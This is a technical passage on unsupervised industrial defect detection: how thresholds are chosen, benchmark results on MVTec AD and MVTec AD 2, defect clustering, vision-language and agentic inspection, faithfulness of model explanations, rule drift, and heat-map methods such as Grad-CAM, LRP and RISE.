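An anomaly score has no natural threshold. If engineers have no defective parts, they score some good parts that they kept out of training and set the threshold above most of those scores. *Low Cost Two-Stage Fabric Defect Detection at the Edge* (2026) describes a system whose first stage measures reconstruction error. On good fabric, the 99th percentile of that error was 0.0189, so a threshold there would reject about 1% of good samples. *Risk-Based Thresholding for Reliable Anomaly Detection in Concentrated Solar Power Plants*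 (2025) describes another common method, which sets the threshold a chosen number of standard deviations above the average score of good samples. For example, if good parts average 2.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, a threshold three standard deviations above the average is 2.9.

Neither calculation refers to defects. An engineer who chooses the 99th percentile is deciding how many good parts the factory is willing to reject, but she is also unknowingly deciding which scratches are acceptable. Suppose a 2.6 mm scratch scores 2.8 and a 3.1 mm scratch scores 2.95. A threshold of 2.9 then gives the factory a limit of roughly 3 mm, which nobody proposed or wrote down and which may contradict the 2 mm limit on the drawing. The limit could be different for scratches that run in another direction. It would also have been higher if the sample of good parts had been more varied, because their scores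 would have spread further.

In the plant that makes 1,000 units a day, a loss of 1% means rejecting about ten good parts for every defective one.

The fabric system's developers lowered the threshold they had calculated from good samples by a factor of 7.7, to 0.00245, in order to catch more defects. At that setting, the first stage flagged all 20 defective images in a benchmark of 249. But the developers had chosen the threshold using those same 249 images, and they say the result is not an independent estimate of how many defects the system would find. Even an independent result of 20 out of 20 would be compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 14%.

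*Dual-Mode Deep Anomaly Detection for Medical Manufacturing* (2025) compares thresholds set with and without labelled defects. In the better of its two detectors, accuracy was 90.3% with the threshold set without labelled defects and 93.1% with the other. The threshold set without them caught more of the defective items (98.3% against 92.2%), but a larger share of the items it rejected were good (15% against 6%). The paper recommends starting with a threshold based on good parts and setting a new one when enough defects have accumulated. This seems sensible, partly because setting the new threshold is an occasion to ask which defects the factory wants to reject.

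According to Vision Systems Design, SwitchOn already includes samples with known defects when it sets the threshold. Human judgment then shapes the criterion again, but only for the defects that someone thought to include.

For some products, no threshold works well. McIntosh and Albu found that the best threshold differs a lot between products, and that some defective pills have scores well within the range for good pills. Any threshold low enough to catch those defective pills would also reject many good ones.

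### MVTec AD

Most of the research uses MVTec AD, a benchmark of 5,354 images from the German machine-vision company MVTec. *Multi-AD* (2026) divides its 15 product types into five textures, such as leather and wood, and ten objects, such as bottles and screws, and counts 73 types of defect. The training images show only good parts and range in number from 60 for toothbrushes to 391 for hazelnuts, according to *Mahalanobis PatchCore* (2026).

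The benchmark allows a comparison of the three families. The scores below measure how much of each real defect a method marks, averaged over many thresholds up to a pixel false-alarm rate of 30%.

| Method | Family | Score on MVTec AD |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder with structural similarity | Reconstruction | 69.4% |
| Autoencoder with pixel differences | Reconstruction | 79.0% |
| Teacher and students, one patch size | Teacher and student | 85.7% |
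| PatchCore, keeping 25% of patches | Memory bank | 93.4% |

Structural similarity did worse here than plain pixel differences, so its advantage on fabrics and nanofibres did not carry over to a wider range of products. The table compares particular early versions and does not show which family is best. Researchers have continued to improve all three.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the usual measure for the simpler task of deciding whether a part is defective at all. It is the chance that a randomly chosen image of a defective part gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen image of a good one. Guessing gives 50%. PatchCore reached 99.1% in 2021, and a combination of three networks using larger images reached 99.6%. Results in 2026 are similar. *Industrial Surface Defect Detection via Diffusion Generation and Asymmetric Student-Teacher Network*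 (2026) reports 100% for bottles, hazelnuts, metal nuts, grids, leather and tiles, and 96.8% for capsules. Heckler-Kram and colleagues call the benchmark nearly perfectly solved.

AUROC does not involve a threshold, but every factory has to choose one. At the threshold that gave the best F1, PatchCore misclassified 42 of the 1,725 test images, or 2.4%. Finding that threshold requires knowing which test images are defective, so a factory that has only good parts should expect to do worse.

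The images are also easier than those from a production line. The 2022 survey *Deep Learning for Unsupervised Anomaly Localization in Industrial Images* criticised the benchmark for having overly consistent lighting, products that are too neatly aligned, and too few functional defects. About 73% of the test images show a defect, but only 0.1% of the parts at SwitchOn's example plant would have one. A modest rate of false rejects therefore hardly matters on the benchmark, but at the plant the false rejects would outnumber the real defects.

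### MVTec AD 2

In *The MVTec AD 2 Dataset*, the company's researchers Heckler-Kram, Neudeck and colleagues (2025) describe a harder successor, with eight new inspection tasks and more than 8,000 high-resolution images. The tasks include transparent and overlapping objects, products whose normal appearance varies a lot, and extremely small defects. Some test images have different lighting from the training images. MVTec keeps the correct answers for part of the test data secret, so developers cannot use them to tune a threshold the way the fabric system's developers did with their benchmark.

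Existing methods averaged below 60% on this dataset for how much of the defective regions they covered. PatchCore scored 93.4% on the same type of measure on the original MVTec AD, but the two figures are strictly comparable only if both were calculated up to the same false-alarm rate.

A 2025 competition, the VAND 3.0 Challenge, used a stricter measure. Each team had to commit to a threshold. The organisers then calculated one F1 score for each product from the pixels of all its images, and averaged the scores over the eight products.

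| Method | Same lighting as in training | Mixed lighting |
|---|---|---|
| ISVL, the winner | 53.8% | 51.4% |
| SuperAD, a memory bank | 47.8% | 43.2% |
| MSFlow, an older method | 21.8% | 9.0% |
| PatchCore | 3.7% | 3.4% |

These are 2025 scores, and newer entries may have passed them. The VAND 4.0 Challenge used MVTec AD 2 again for its industrial track in April and May 2026. One entry was *SuperADD* (2026), a successor to SuperAD with a newer pretrained network.

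The 99% AUROC and the 54% F1 are not directly comparable, because the AUROC scores whole images and needs no threshold, while this F1 scores single pixels and depends on one. An F1 of 54% could mean that 46% of the marked pixels are not defective and that 46% of the defective pixels are unmarked. A system that outlines defects this poorly might still reject most of the parts it should. But pooling the pixels gives large defects more weight, so a system could miss many tiny defects without losing much of its score.

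Even so, the results show that near-perfect scores on MVTec AD are a poor guide to performance on harder products. Changes in lighting explain only a small part of the difficulty for the best methods, since the winner scored just 54% under the lighting it had trained on. The memory bank principle is not the cause either, since SuperAD took its basic idea from PatchCore and scored 44 points more, with better pretrained features and a more varied choice of reference images. Two systems can therefore learn from the same good parts, use the same kind of rule, and still differ in what they classify as normal.

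### The claim of three to five good parts

Companies advertise that their systems need fewer and fewer examples. SwitchOn claims that its system needs about 200 images of good parts and 45 minutes of set-up, and that its real-world accuracy is about 99.5%. The accuracy figure is not informative by itself, because at a defect rate of 0.1%, a machine that accepted every part would be right 99.9% of the time.

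Ubergizmo's *Factory AI That Learns From Good Parts, Not Defect Photos* (2026) reports a more ambitious claim by the company A.I.MATICS, that a quality engineer can set up its AIM-T1 system for small electronic parts with three to five good samples in about four hours instead of 72. An early version is running on a connector line in Vietnam, where the company reports up to 75,000 inspections a day. The reporter treats the company's technical terms as marketing and says the important question is whether the system can work this way without too many false alarms. The article gives no error rates to answer this.

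The claim has some support. Five images would give PatchCore 3,920 patches, and Roth and colleagues found that PatchCore could match the best earlier methods with a fifth of the usual training images. But extra patches from the same five parts cannot show how the product varies between batches, moulds or suppliers. Three parts may be enough for a connector that always looks the same, but they would not be enough for wood.

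### When a departure is not a defect

Suppose engineers train PatchCore on spotless examples of the polished steel part from earlier, for which the drawing allows scratches up to 2 mm. A part with a 1 mm scratch is acceptable, but PatchCore may well reject it because the scratched patches are far from anything in the bank. The engineers can add parts with permitted scratches to the bank, but PatchCore may then miss a 10 mm scratch, because each of its patches looks like a piece of a permitted one. Its score depends on how much of the surroundings the pretrained network includes in each patch, which nobody has set to match the 2 mm limit. A written limit, like the ones Bosch applies to the marks its networks find, handles both cases easily.

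Differences between photographs raise the score too. Heckler-Kram and colleagues list ageing lamps, stray light, and changes in the product's position or the camera's angle and focus, all of which can cause false rejects. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) found that PatchCore performed noticeably worse after a change in how software resized the images.

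The usual remedy is to add altered copies of the good images to the training set. *SuperADD*, for example, varies their brightness so that the memory bank covers parts under different lighting. Roth and colleagues used no such copies in their main tests, because choosing them requires prior knowledge of which changes leave a good part good. A system trained to accept darker images, for instance, may also accept a part that has darkened from overheating. The choice of alterations is therefore another acceptance criterion, though it is easy to mistake for a technical setting.

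Some defects look normal in every individual patch. Heckler-Kram and colleagues distinguish visible damage from logical anomalies, such as two components that have swapped places. PatchCore compares every test patch with the whole bank of stored patches, regardless of where on the product each stored patch came from. This helps when parts arrive in different positions, but it also means that a flawless component in the wrong place can closely match a stored patch.

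## Forming categories and verdicts without labelled examples

An anomaly score does not show what type of defect a product has, so a plant still needs categories to trace defects to their causes. Some systems form these categories themselves from unsorted photographs. Others use a written description to judge a product that was not in their training images.

### Grouping defects by similarity

Clustering starts with a network that turns each suspicious region of an image into a list of numbers, called a feature vector, much as PatchCore does with its patches. An algorithm then puts similar vectors into the same group. A common one, k-means, starts with *k* provisional centres, assigns every vector to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its vectors, and repeats this until nothing changes. Each round reduces the total squared distance between the vectors *v* and the centres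 *μ* of their groups *G*:

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{v \in G_k} \lVert v - \mu_k \rVert^2$$

Afterwards, a person can look at a few members of each group and give it a name.

In *AnomalyNCD*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2024) train the network while it forms the groups. Their method uses unlabelled photographs of one product and labelled defects from an unrelated product, by default aircraft engine blades. Someone must also set the number of groups in advance.

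An anomaly detector first scores every pixel. To turn the scores into outlined regions, the method tries 64 thresholds and counts the separate regions at each. It then finds the most common count and the longest unbroken run of thresholds that gives that count. If the run is very short, the method treats the image as faultless. Otherwise it uses the lowest threshold in the run and cuts out a square around each region.

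A vision transformer then summarises each cut-out as a vector. In the transformer's last nine layers, this vector can draw only on patches inside the outline. Without this restriction, a pretrained transformer attended to the most prominent object, such as the wires of a metal grid, instead of the damage.

Since the cut-outs have no labels, the method makes its own. It produces two randomly altered copies of each one, and the network's answer for one copy becomes the target for the other. The target comes from a sharpened softmax, which divides the scores by a small number before taking exponentials. Dividing the scores of 2, 1 and 0 from the earlier training example by 0.5 raises the largest probability from 0.67 to 0.87. Training therefore reinforces the network's own leanings. (An extra term in the loss discourages it from putting everything into one group.)

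The resulting groups have numbers instead of names, so researchers have to match them to human categories before scoring them. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the most agreement. In this invented example with 100 defects, it pairs scratches with group 2, stains with group 1 and dents with group 3, so 72 defects count as correct.

| Human label | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
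|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch | 2 | 30 | 8 |
| Stain | 25 | 5 | 0 |
| Dent | 3 | 10 | 17 |

A factory without labels can't do this matching, so its staff have to look at the groups to work out what they mean. The F1 scores below therefore measure how well the groups agree with human categories when they are named in the way that gives the highest score.

| Method | MVTec AD | Magnetic tiles |
|---|---|---|
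| Earlier clustering method, unsorted images only | 0.604 | 0.346 |
| AnomalyNCD, unsorted images of the product only | 0.712 | 0.509 |
| AnomalyNCD with PatchCore, which also needs good parts | 0.769 | 0.617 |

Huang and colleagues left out images with several types of defect, though they say such images are common in industry. The groups depend on choices that look purely technical. When the threshold for outlining defects was fixed at 0.9, the score of 0.712 fell to 0.337. The groups also depend on which product the borrowed labels come from. For carpet defects, one measure of agreement with the human categories (1 is perfect) was 0.86 when the labelled defects came from metal nuts and 0.65 when they came from transistors.

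Because the number of groups is fixed, a new kind of defect that appears later will be put in an existing group, like the tow hook with an unlisted defect. *ProtoAnomalyNCD* (2025), a later method of the same type, also aims to detect such defects.

### When a sensible grouping is useless

Suppose a network represents each defect with two numbers, one for shape and one for brightness, and the plant changed a lamp halfway through collecting the photographs.

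| Defect | Old lamp | New lamp |
|---|---|---|
| Scratch | (1, 2) | (1, 6) |
| Stain | (2, 2) | (2, 6) |

K-means with two groups can separate scratches from stains, with a total squared distance of 16, or images taken under the old lamp from those taken under the new one, with a total of 1. K-means minimises this total, so the grouping by lamp is far better by that criterion. The images in each group are alike, but the grouping tells an engineer nothing about the cause of the scratches.

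The altered copies in AnomalyNCD give some protection. Their colours vary at random, and the network is trained to give both copies the same answer, which pushes it to ignore colour. The drawback, as with altered images of good parts in anomaly detection, is that a heat stain and a water stain that differ only in colour become harder to separate.

Huang and colleagues report some groups that don't match human categories. Without labelled defects from another product, their method grouped a hole in a carpet with the cuts, and a cut in leather with the pokes. They add that people tend to confuse these defects too. The mistake might not matter for repairs, but a plant trying to find the machine that caused the defect could search in the wrong place.

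Even a grouping that matches the human labels perfectly may not sort defects by cause. Two machines may leave identical scratches, and no grouping based on the image alone can tell which machine made them. One worn tool may also scratch some parts and dent others. A system that somehow grouped those scratches and dents together would be useful to the engineer but would score lower on the benchmark, because the human labels separate them.

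### Judging a part from words

Vision-language models connect images with text. One influential model, CLIP, has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Its training used photographs with captions, and adjusted the weights so that a photograph and its own caption have vectors pointing in similar directions. Cosine similarity measures this:

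$$\cos(v,t) = \frac{v \cdot t}{\lVert v \rVert\,\lVert t \rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. An engineer can write two sentences, such as "a photo of a flawless screw" and "a photo of a damaged screw", and compare a new image with both. If the similarities are 0.24 and 0.26, the system might divide them by 0.01 and apply softmax, which gives "damaged" a probability of 0.88. *Deciding Without Pointing* (Lee, 2026) explains that CLIP-based methods make the same comparison for separate patches of the image, which also shows where the damage might be.

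This gives people a criterion in words again, but "damaged" does not set a fixed limit the way "2 mm" does. Its meaning to the model depends on the photographs that other people have captioned with similar words, and few of those captions were written with something like the sealing line of a fuel injector in mind.

Multimodal language models go further and answer in sentences. They convert the image into vectors, process these together with the words of a question, and generate an answer piece by piece. *GenAU* (2026) uses one such model to detect a defect, outline it, name its type and describe it. In *IndusAgent* (2026), the model also describes what a faultless version of the part should look like, using only the image under inspection and its general knowledge. Nobody at the plant has approved that description, and if the model mistakes a missing hole for part of the design, it treats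 the missing hole as normal. *IndusAgent* has a measuring tool, but the tool returns distances in pixels without calibration, so *IndusAgent* could not apply the 2 mm limit either.

Lee tested Clef-flash, a model that gives probabilities for "true" and "false" instead of writing text. Lee did not prepare it with images of the products, but its training data are secret and may have included the benchmarks. Its AUROC was 92.4% on MVTec AD and 66.8% on the harder MVTec AD 2. On the pill images in MVTec AD it was 51.7%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. With the default threshold, the model caught only 43.6% of the defective items in MVTec AD. With a threshold based on 30 good images, it caught 71.2% but also rejected 3.6% of the good items.

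Words did help with logical anomalies, such as a missing component. Clef-flash did no better than guessing on these (AUROC 46.6%) until Lee added one sentence stating what the product normally contains, which raised the score to 70.5%. An overseer who can improve a rule by writing a sentence has regained some control. But at the default threshold, the model now flagged good products almost as often as faulty ones, which nobody could have predicted from reading the sentence.

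### How well the models inspect

The usual test for models that answer questions is MMAD, which *Towards Explainable Industrial Anomaly Detection via Knowledge-Guided Latent Reasoning* (2026) describes as the first systematic benchmark for reasoning about industrial anomalies. Its average covers seven tasks, some of them much easier than inspection. *ADClaw* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 76.1% for Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model. The model scores 92.9% on identifying the object but only 65.0% on judging whether it is defective, where guessing would score 50%. The paper's own system does best on that question, with 75.0%. If it were equally accurate on good and bad parts, it would reject about 250 good parts a day at the plant that makes 1,000 parts a day.

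In *MMVIAD*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on two-second videos in which the camera moves about 120 degrees around an object. The videos are computer renderings, so the researchers could tell exactly when each defect is visible. Three experts and five other people answered the same four questions as the models, on a sample of 621 clips.

| | Is there a defect? | What type? | When is it visible? | What is the object? |
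|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 91.2% | 77.8% | 82.3% | 93.7% |
| Other people | 87.3% | 67.1% | 78.4% | 91.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.3% | 41.6% | 48.5% | 87.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 64.1% | 37.9% | 50.5% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 35.1% | 31.0% | 30.9% | 69.5% |

About 65% of the clips in the whole collection show a defective object. If the test clips have the same mix, a program that always answered "defective" would beat GPT-5.4 in the first column and come within about four points of Gemini. A program that always answered "normal" would get 35.1%, the same as Qwen. Newer models may do better, and performance on rendered objects may not carry over to real ones.

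Additional training on such videos raised Qwen's average over the four questions from 45.0% to 57.5% on object types left out of the training. Gemini scored 63.9% in Zhao and colleagues' own table, although they call Qwen's result the best overall.

### Inspection agents

An inspector who is unsure about a mark tilts the part, fetches a good one or takes out a gauge. *工程·新视界｜从“报警”到“判断”* (2026), an announcement on the Chinese science news site 科学网, presents a review led by Hunan University researchers that proposes "agentic" inspection, which works in a similar way. When the evidence on a part is insufficient, the system can obtain images from another angle or under different light, look up good examples and process documents, take measurements, or request human review. It then assesses whether it can reach a verdict or needs to continue.

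ADClaw, the system by Wu and colleagues, implements part of this. People first write down which parts a product has and which rules apply to them. A language model proposes a possible defect and writes a short program to test it, using tools that outline components or compare them with good examples. In one case, the model suspected a missing screw. Its checks found every expected component, but one washer had an abnormal shape, and the system changed its diagnosis to a broken washer. A formula then combines the tools' anomaly scores *s*:

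$$s_h = \frac{\sum_e w_e\, q_e\, s_e}{\sum_e w_e\, q_e}$$

Each tool has a fixed weight *w*, and its result has a validity score *q* between 0 and 1. The system counts the suspicion as supported only if the combined score exceeds a threshold and the tools' results agree well enough on the defect's type and location.

On a benchmark that includes logical anomalies, ADClaw had an AUROC of 84.1%, compared with 80.9% for an agent that used the same tools but could not write its own checks. The comparison with other methods is less reliable. Wu and colleagues report 70.1% on MVTec AD for WinCLIP, an early CLIP-based method, but Lee obtained 90.3% and WinCLIP's developers reported 91.8%.

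ADClaw can also choose more views, but only by rendering a stored 3D scan from other angles. Two views aimed at suspicious shapes covered 71.3% of the defective area, compared with 56.8% for two evenly spaced views. Even a version that stops as soon as it has enough evidence averaged 27 seconds per image, and it finished without failing in 94% of cases. At that speed, the connector line in Vietnam, with up to 75,000 inspections a day, would need about 24 copies running at once.

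Human review also has limited capacity. *RobustDefect-LLM* sends an image to a person if the network's highest probability is below 0.90 or is less than 0.10 above the second-highest. This rule caught both of the network's errors, but it sent 237 of the 270 test images to a person.

How an inspection system handles missing evidence matters more for safety than how many tools it has. An anomaly detector accepts a part unless it detects an anomaly. *Task-Specified Active Metrological Inspection with Measurement-Steered VLA Manipulation and Deterministic Evidence Gating* (2026) applies the opposite rule to physical measurement, allowing a part to pass only if the system has complete and admissible evidence for every characteristic the specification requires. An overseer can check that condition without understanding the model that planned the measurements.

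### What a written justification reports

A sentence such as "rejected because of a scratch near the left edge" may be only a plausible description that the model generated alongside its verdict, even though it reads like the reason for that verdict. An overseer who relies on it would then have no warning that the verdict depended on something else.

The language model in *RobustDefect-LLM* never receives the image. It writes a report from data fields that describe the finished verdict, including the category, confidence and severity. Software checks the report against those fields, and all 100 test reports passed. Because the model receives only the finished verdict, its text can neither change that verdict nor explain it. The developers also assigned a fixed severity to each category, so a report will rate even a deep scratch as "low", like every other scratch.

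ADClaw also sets its verdict before it writes the explanation. But the explanation refers to stored measurements and rules, and the formula shows which measurements entered the score. An auditor can therefore recalculate the last step, although the measurements come partly from networks whose features nobody can read.

Other models learn to write reasoning before the answer, which does not guarantee that the answer follows from it. Zhao and colleagues made their training examples by giving Gemini the correct answers and having it write the reasoning that leads to them. A model trained on these examples learns what a good justification looks like, but it may not learn to rely on the evidence it mentions. *IAD-R1* (2025) shows a case in which Claude Sonnet 4 gave the right verdict with flawed reasoning, though this is one example that the developers of a competing model selected.

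The largest set of ratings comes from Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AnomalyJev*. Two experts gave more than 1,600 ratings to 640 explanations by 11 models. The researchers also built an automatic scorer, which extracts the defect type and location from each explanation and compares them with the known answer. On one of its two measures, its scores correlated at 0.94 with the experts' ratings. The researchers then ran the scorer on 11,586 explanations and found that models specialised in anomalies did not consistently explain better than general ones. They also cite evidence that GPT-4o, used as a judge, gives good scores to fluent explanations that are factually wrong. This is a reason for caution about *GenAU*, which rates its written reasoning with a GPT-based score.

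Wang and colleagues' "faithfulness" measure tests whether an explanation is true of the part. An explanation can pass by naming a real scratch even if the network rejected the part because of a reflection. Oversight depends on whether the explanation gives the network's reason for the verdict, and to test that, someone has to change what the explanation cites. If an engineer edits the scratch out of the photograph and the network still rejects the part, the scratch was not necessary for the verdict.

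Lee ran tests of this kind on Clef-flash, which writes no text but has a final stage that attends to parts of the image. On defective items, this attention tended to rank the defect below the rest of the image, and hiding the whole image from that stage changed no verdicts at the default threshold. Yet replacing pieces of the image with pieces from a good product showed that the verdict did depend on the defective area. An attention map would be a natural thing to show an operator, but it would usually have pointed away from the defect the model was using. A written explanation could be wrong about the model in the same way, and comparing it with the correct answer would not reveal this.

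### Rules that change in service

The networks in ADClaw are static, meaning their weights do not change during use. An engineer could instead let a system keep learning from the parts it inspects, so that it adapts to new suppliers and ageing lamps. The rule it applies can then drift away from the rule that someone tested and approved.

Suppose a memory bank stores every part the system accepts and, for simplicity, records only how dull the surface is. At approval, the stored parts have a dullness of 0, and the system accepts any part within 3 of a stored one. A polishing tool then starts to wear out.

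| Part | Dullness | Distance to nearest stored part | Updated rule | Approved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.5 | 2.5 | Accept and store | Accept |
| Second | 5.0 | 2.5 | Accept and store | Reject |
| Third | 7.5 | 2.5 | Accept and store | Reject |

The threshold remains 3 throughout, so an overseer who checks the settings will see nothing unusual.

Human corrections may not prevent this. Reviewers mostly see rejected parts, so they will mainly correct false rejects. If the system learns only from these corrections, nearly all of them push it towards accepting more parts.

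Versioning makes such changes visible. The plant saves everything that determines a verdict, including the weights, memory bank, threshold and image-preparation software, and records which version produced each verdict. An auditor can then run a disputed photograph through the version that produced its verdict, and engineers can restore an earlier version. They can also test each new version on the same set of parts before using it. In the example, a test part with a dullness of 5 would reveal the change after the first update. A test set with only spotless and badly damaged parts would not reveal it, so the set has to include borderline cases.

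Freezing the model goes further, because the model's approved rule stays in use until someone approves another. A proposed rule for drug manufacture would exclude self-updating models from critical uses for this reason. Neither measure makes the weights readable, and a frozen model can still become less accurate as lamps and materials change.

An inspection agent could check two identical parts differently even if its weights are frozen. ADClaw's language model writes new checks for each part, and language models usually choose their words partly at random. To reproduce a verdict, the plant would have to keep the instructions, the product rules and the program written for that part, as well as the frozen weights. If the model runs on a supplier's servers, the plant can freeze it only while the supplier keeps that version available.

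## Explaining a network's decision, and testing the explanation

A plant that has kept the exact version of a network can reproduce any of its verdicts, but reproducing a verdict does not show which part of the image led to it. A heat map is meant to show this by colouring each region according to how much it contributed to the verdict. Four common methods define "contributed" differently, so they can produce four different maps for the same image and network.

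### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) was designed for convolutional networks. It starts from the last convolutional layer because that layer's feature maps respond to fairly complex patterns but still record where each pattern is in the image. In Tolani's wafer network, these would be the 128 maps, each a 10 by 10 grid of numbers.

The method takes the score $y^c$ for a category *c*, before softmax, and works backwards as in training. But it stops at the feature maps and calculates how much the score would change if each number in them rose slightly. Averaging these gradients over the *Z* positions of feature map $A^k$ gives one weight for the whole map:

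$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}$$

Grad-CAM then adds up the feature maps, multiplied by their weights, and replaces negative results with zero (the function called ReLU):

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose one feature map responds to thin dark lines, with a value of 4 at the top left and a weight of 0.5 for "scratch". Another responds to smooth surface, with a value of 3 at the bottom right and a weight of −0.2. The heat map's value at the top left is 4 × 0.5 = 2. At the bottom right, 3 × −0.2 gives −0.6, which is replaced with zero. Software then enlarges the small grid to the size of the photograph and colours it.

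Selvaraju and colleagues set the negative values to zero because the maps otherwise sometimes highlighted more than the chosen category. As a result, the maps don't show evidence against that category. They are also coarse, at 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes. Each cell can depend on a much larger patch of the image than it covers, so the colour may be some distance from whatever caused it. In Tolani's network, the patch spans 76 of the 160 positions across the image.

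### Attention rollout

In a plain vision transformer, the classifier usually reads a single list of numbers, the class token, which collects information from the image patches through attention. The attention weights in the last layer show which patches the class token drew on in that layer. But by then each patch has absorbed information from other patches, so a high weight on a patch does not mean the information came from that part of the image.

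Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, trace the information back to the input. A transformer layer adds the result of attention to what was already there, so they average each layer's attention matrix *A* with the identity matrix *I*, which represents every patch keeping its own content. They then multiply the matrices from the first layer to the last:

$$\hat{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}A^{(\ell)} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R^{(\ell)} = \hat{A}^{(\ell)}R^{(\ell-1)}, \qquad R^{(0)} = I$$

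The class token's row in the final *R* becomes the heat map. Suppose that in the first of two layers, patch B puts all its attention on patch A, and in the second, the class token puts all its attention on patch B. The last layer's attention points only to B, but rollout assigns 0.25 to both A and B, because half of B's content after the first layer came from A.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on text. Their network predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural, and they measured each word's importance by blanking it out. Rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with that importance, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's attention alone. On a second network, which classified the sentiment of sentences, rollout's correlation with another measure of importance was only 0.13. Abnar and Zuidema warn that the method relies on many simplifying assumptions. *Interior interpretability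 with attention rollout* (2026) likewise treats rollout as a description of how attention passes information along, not of how the network's internal numbers change.

Rollout also produces only one map per image, regardless of category. The map is the same whether the question is why the network answered "scratch" or why it did not answer "stain". *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) combines gradients with relevance scores to make maps for transformers that depend on the category.

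### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Those relevance scores come from layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, which divides the network's output among the pixels as if it were a sum of money. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require the total relevance *R* to stay the same from layer to layer, so that the shares of all the pixels add up to the output *f(x)*:

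$$f(x) = \sum_k R_k^{(l+1)} = \sum_i R_i^{(l)} = \dots = \sum_d R_d^{(1)}$$

A unit *k* passes its relevance back to the units that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed. If unit *i* has the value $a_i$ and its connection to *k* has the weight $w_{ik}$, its share is:

$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}\,R_k$$

If a score of 2 for "scratch" is the sum of contributions of 3 from one feature and −1 from another, LRP assigns them relevances of 3 and −1. It then divides each feature's relevance among that feature's inputs, and repeats this until it reaches the pixels. Unlike Grad-CAM, LRP keeps the negative values, so a map can show evidence for the verdict in red and evidence against it in blue.

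The formula produces very large shares when contributions nearly cancel. A unit with a relevance of 1 and contributions of 3 and −2.99 would pass back 300 and −299. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods*, which applies LRP to images of tissue, uses a common correction that adds a small constant ε to the magnitude of the denominator. With the paper's value of ε = 1, the two shares shrink to about 2.97 and −2.96, but they add up to about 0.01 instead of 1. The correction therefore loses some of the conservation that defined the method.

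Conservation does not determine a single map either. Bach and colleagues give an example of a rule that satisfies it and still assigns every pixel the same sign as the verdict, which would hide all contrary evidence. Different layers often use different rules, so an auditor who receives an "LRP map" needs to know which ones produced it. (Researchers have used LRP to find networks that gave correct verdicts for the wrong reasons.)

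### RISE

The other methods need access to the inside of the network. RISE needs only its outputs, so a plant could use it on a finished model from a supplier. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover random parts of the image, record the network's confidence each time, and rate a pixel by the average confidence when it was visible. With *N* random masks $M_i$, the importance of pixel λ in image *I* is:

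$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N\,\mathbb{E}[M]}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\,M_i(\lambda)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying each pixel by the mask's value at that pixel, and $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average share of the image that stays visible.

Suppose an image has four regions, A to D, and a scratch in A. There are six ways to leave two regions visible. If the network's confidence in "scratch" is 0.9 whenever A is visible and 0.1 otherwise, A gets a score of 0.9. B is visible once with A and twice without it, so its score is (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.37, and C and D get the same score.

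In practice, RISE makes each mask by smoothly enlarging a coarse random grid and shifting it by a random amount. Masking pixels one by one would require far more samples and could affect the network's output in odd ways. In one example from the RISE paper, a network's labels for a photograph of sheep included both "sheep" and "cow", and the RISE map for "cow" was centred on the one black sheep.

The method is slow because it runs the network thousands of times per image. It also measures how the network responds to partly blacked-out images, which are unlike anything on the production line.

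### The deletion test

People usually judge a heat map by whether it covers the defect. Petsiuk and colleagues object that this tests whether the map agrees with a person. If a network recognises cars by the road under them, a faithful map should highlight the road, but that map would score poorly when compared with the car's outline.

Their deletion test instead measures faithfulness, or how well the map identifies what the network based its decision on. A program removes pixels in order of claimed importance, starting with the highest, and tracks the network's confidence in its original answer. If the map is faithful, confidence should drop sharply early on. The score is the area under the curve of confidence against pixels removed, so lower is better. Here are two invented maps of the same image.

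| Pixels removed | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence with map 1 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Confidence with map 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.55 |

The area for each quarter is the average of the confidence at its two ends, multiplied by 0.25. For map 1, the total area is 0.25 × (0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.25. The network could do without the pixels that map 2 ranked first.

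The insertion test runs the other way, adding pixels to an empty or blurred image in order of importance, so a higher area is better. The two tests reward different maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) reports that deletion favours maps that pick out small regions sharply, while insertion favours more spread-out ones. It prefers deletion because the first and most important steps stay close to the real image. (Its own method happens to do best on deletion.)

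Both tests require deciding what "removing" a pixel means. Petsiuk and colleagues replace deleted pixels with a constant value rather than blurring them, because a good network can often reconstruct a small blurred region from its surroundings. But constant patches can create new evidence. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues note that a network may classify an oval region on a plain background as a balloon.

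### Four networks and their heat maps

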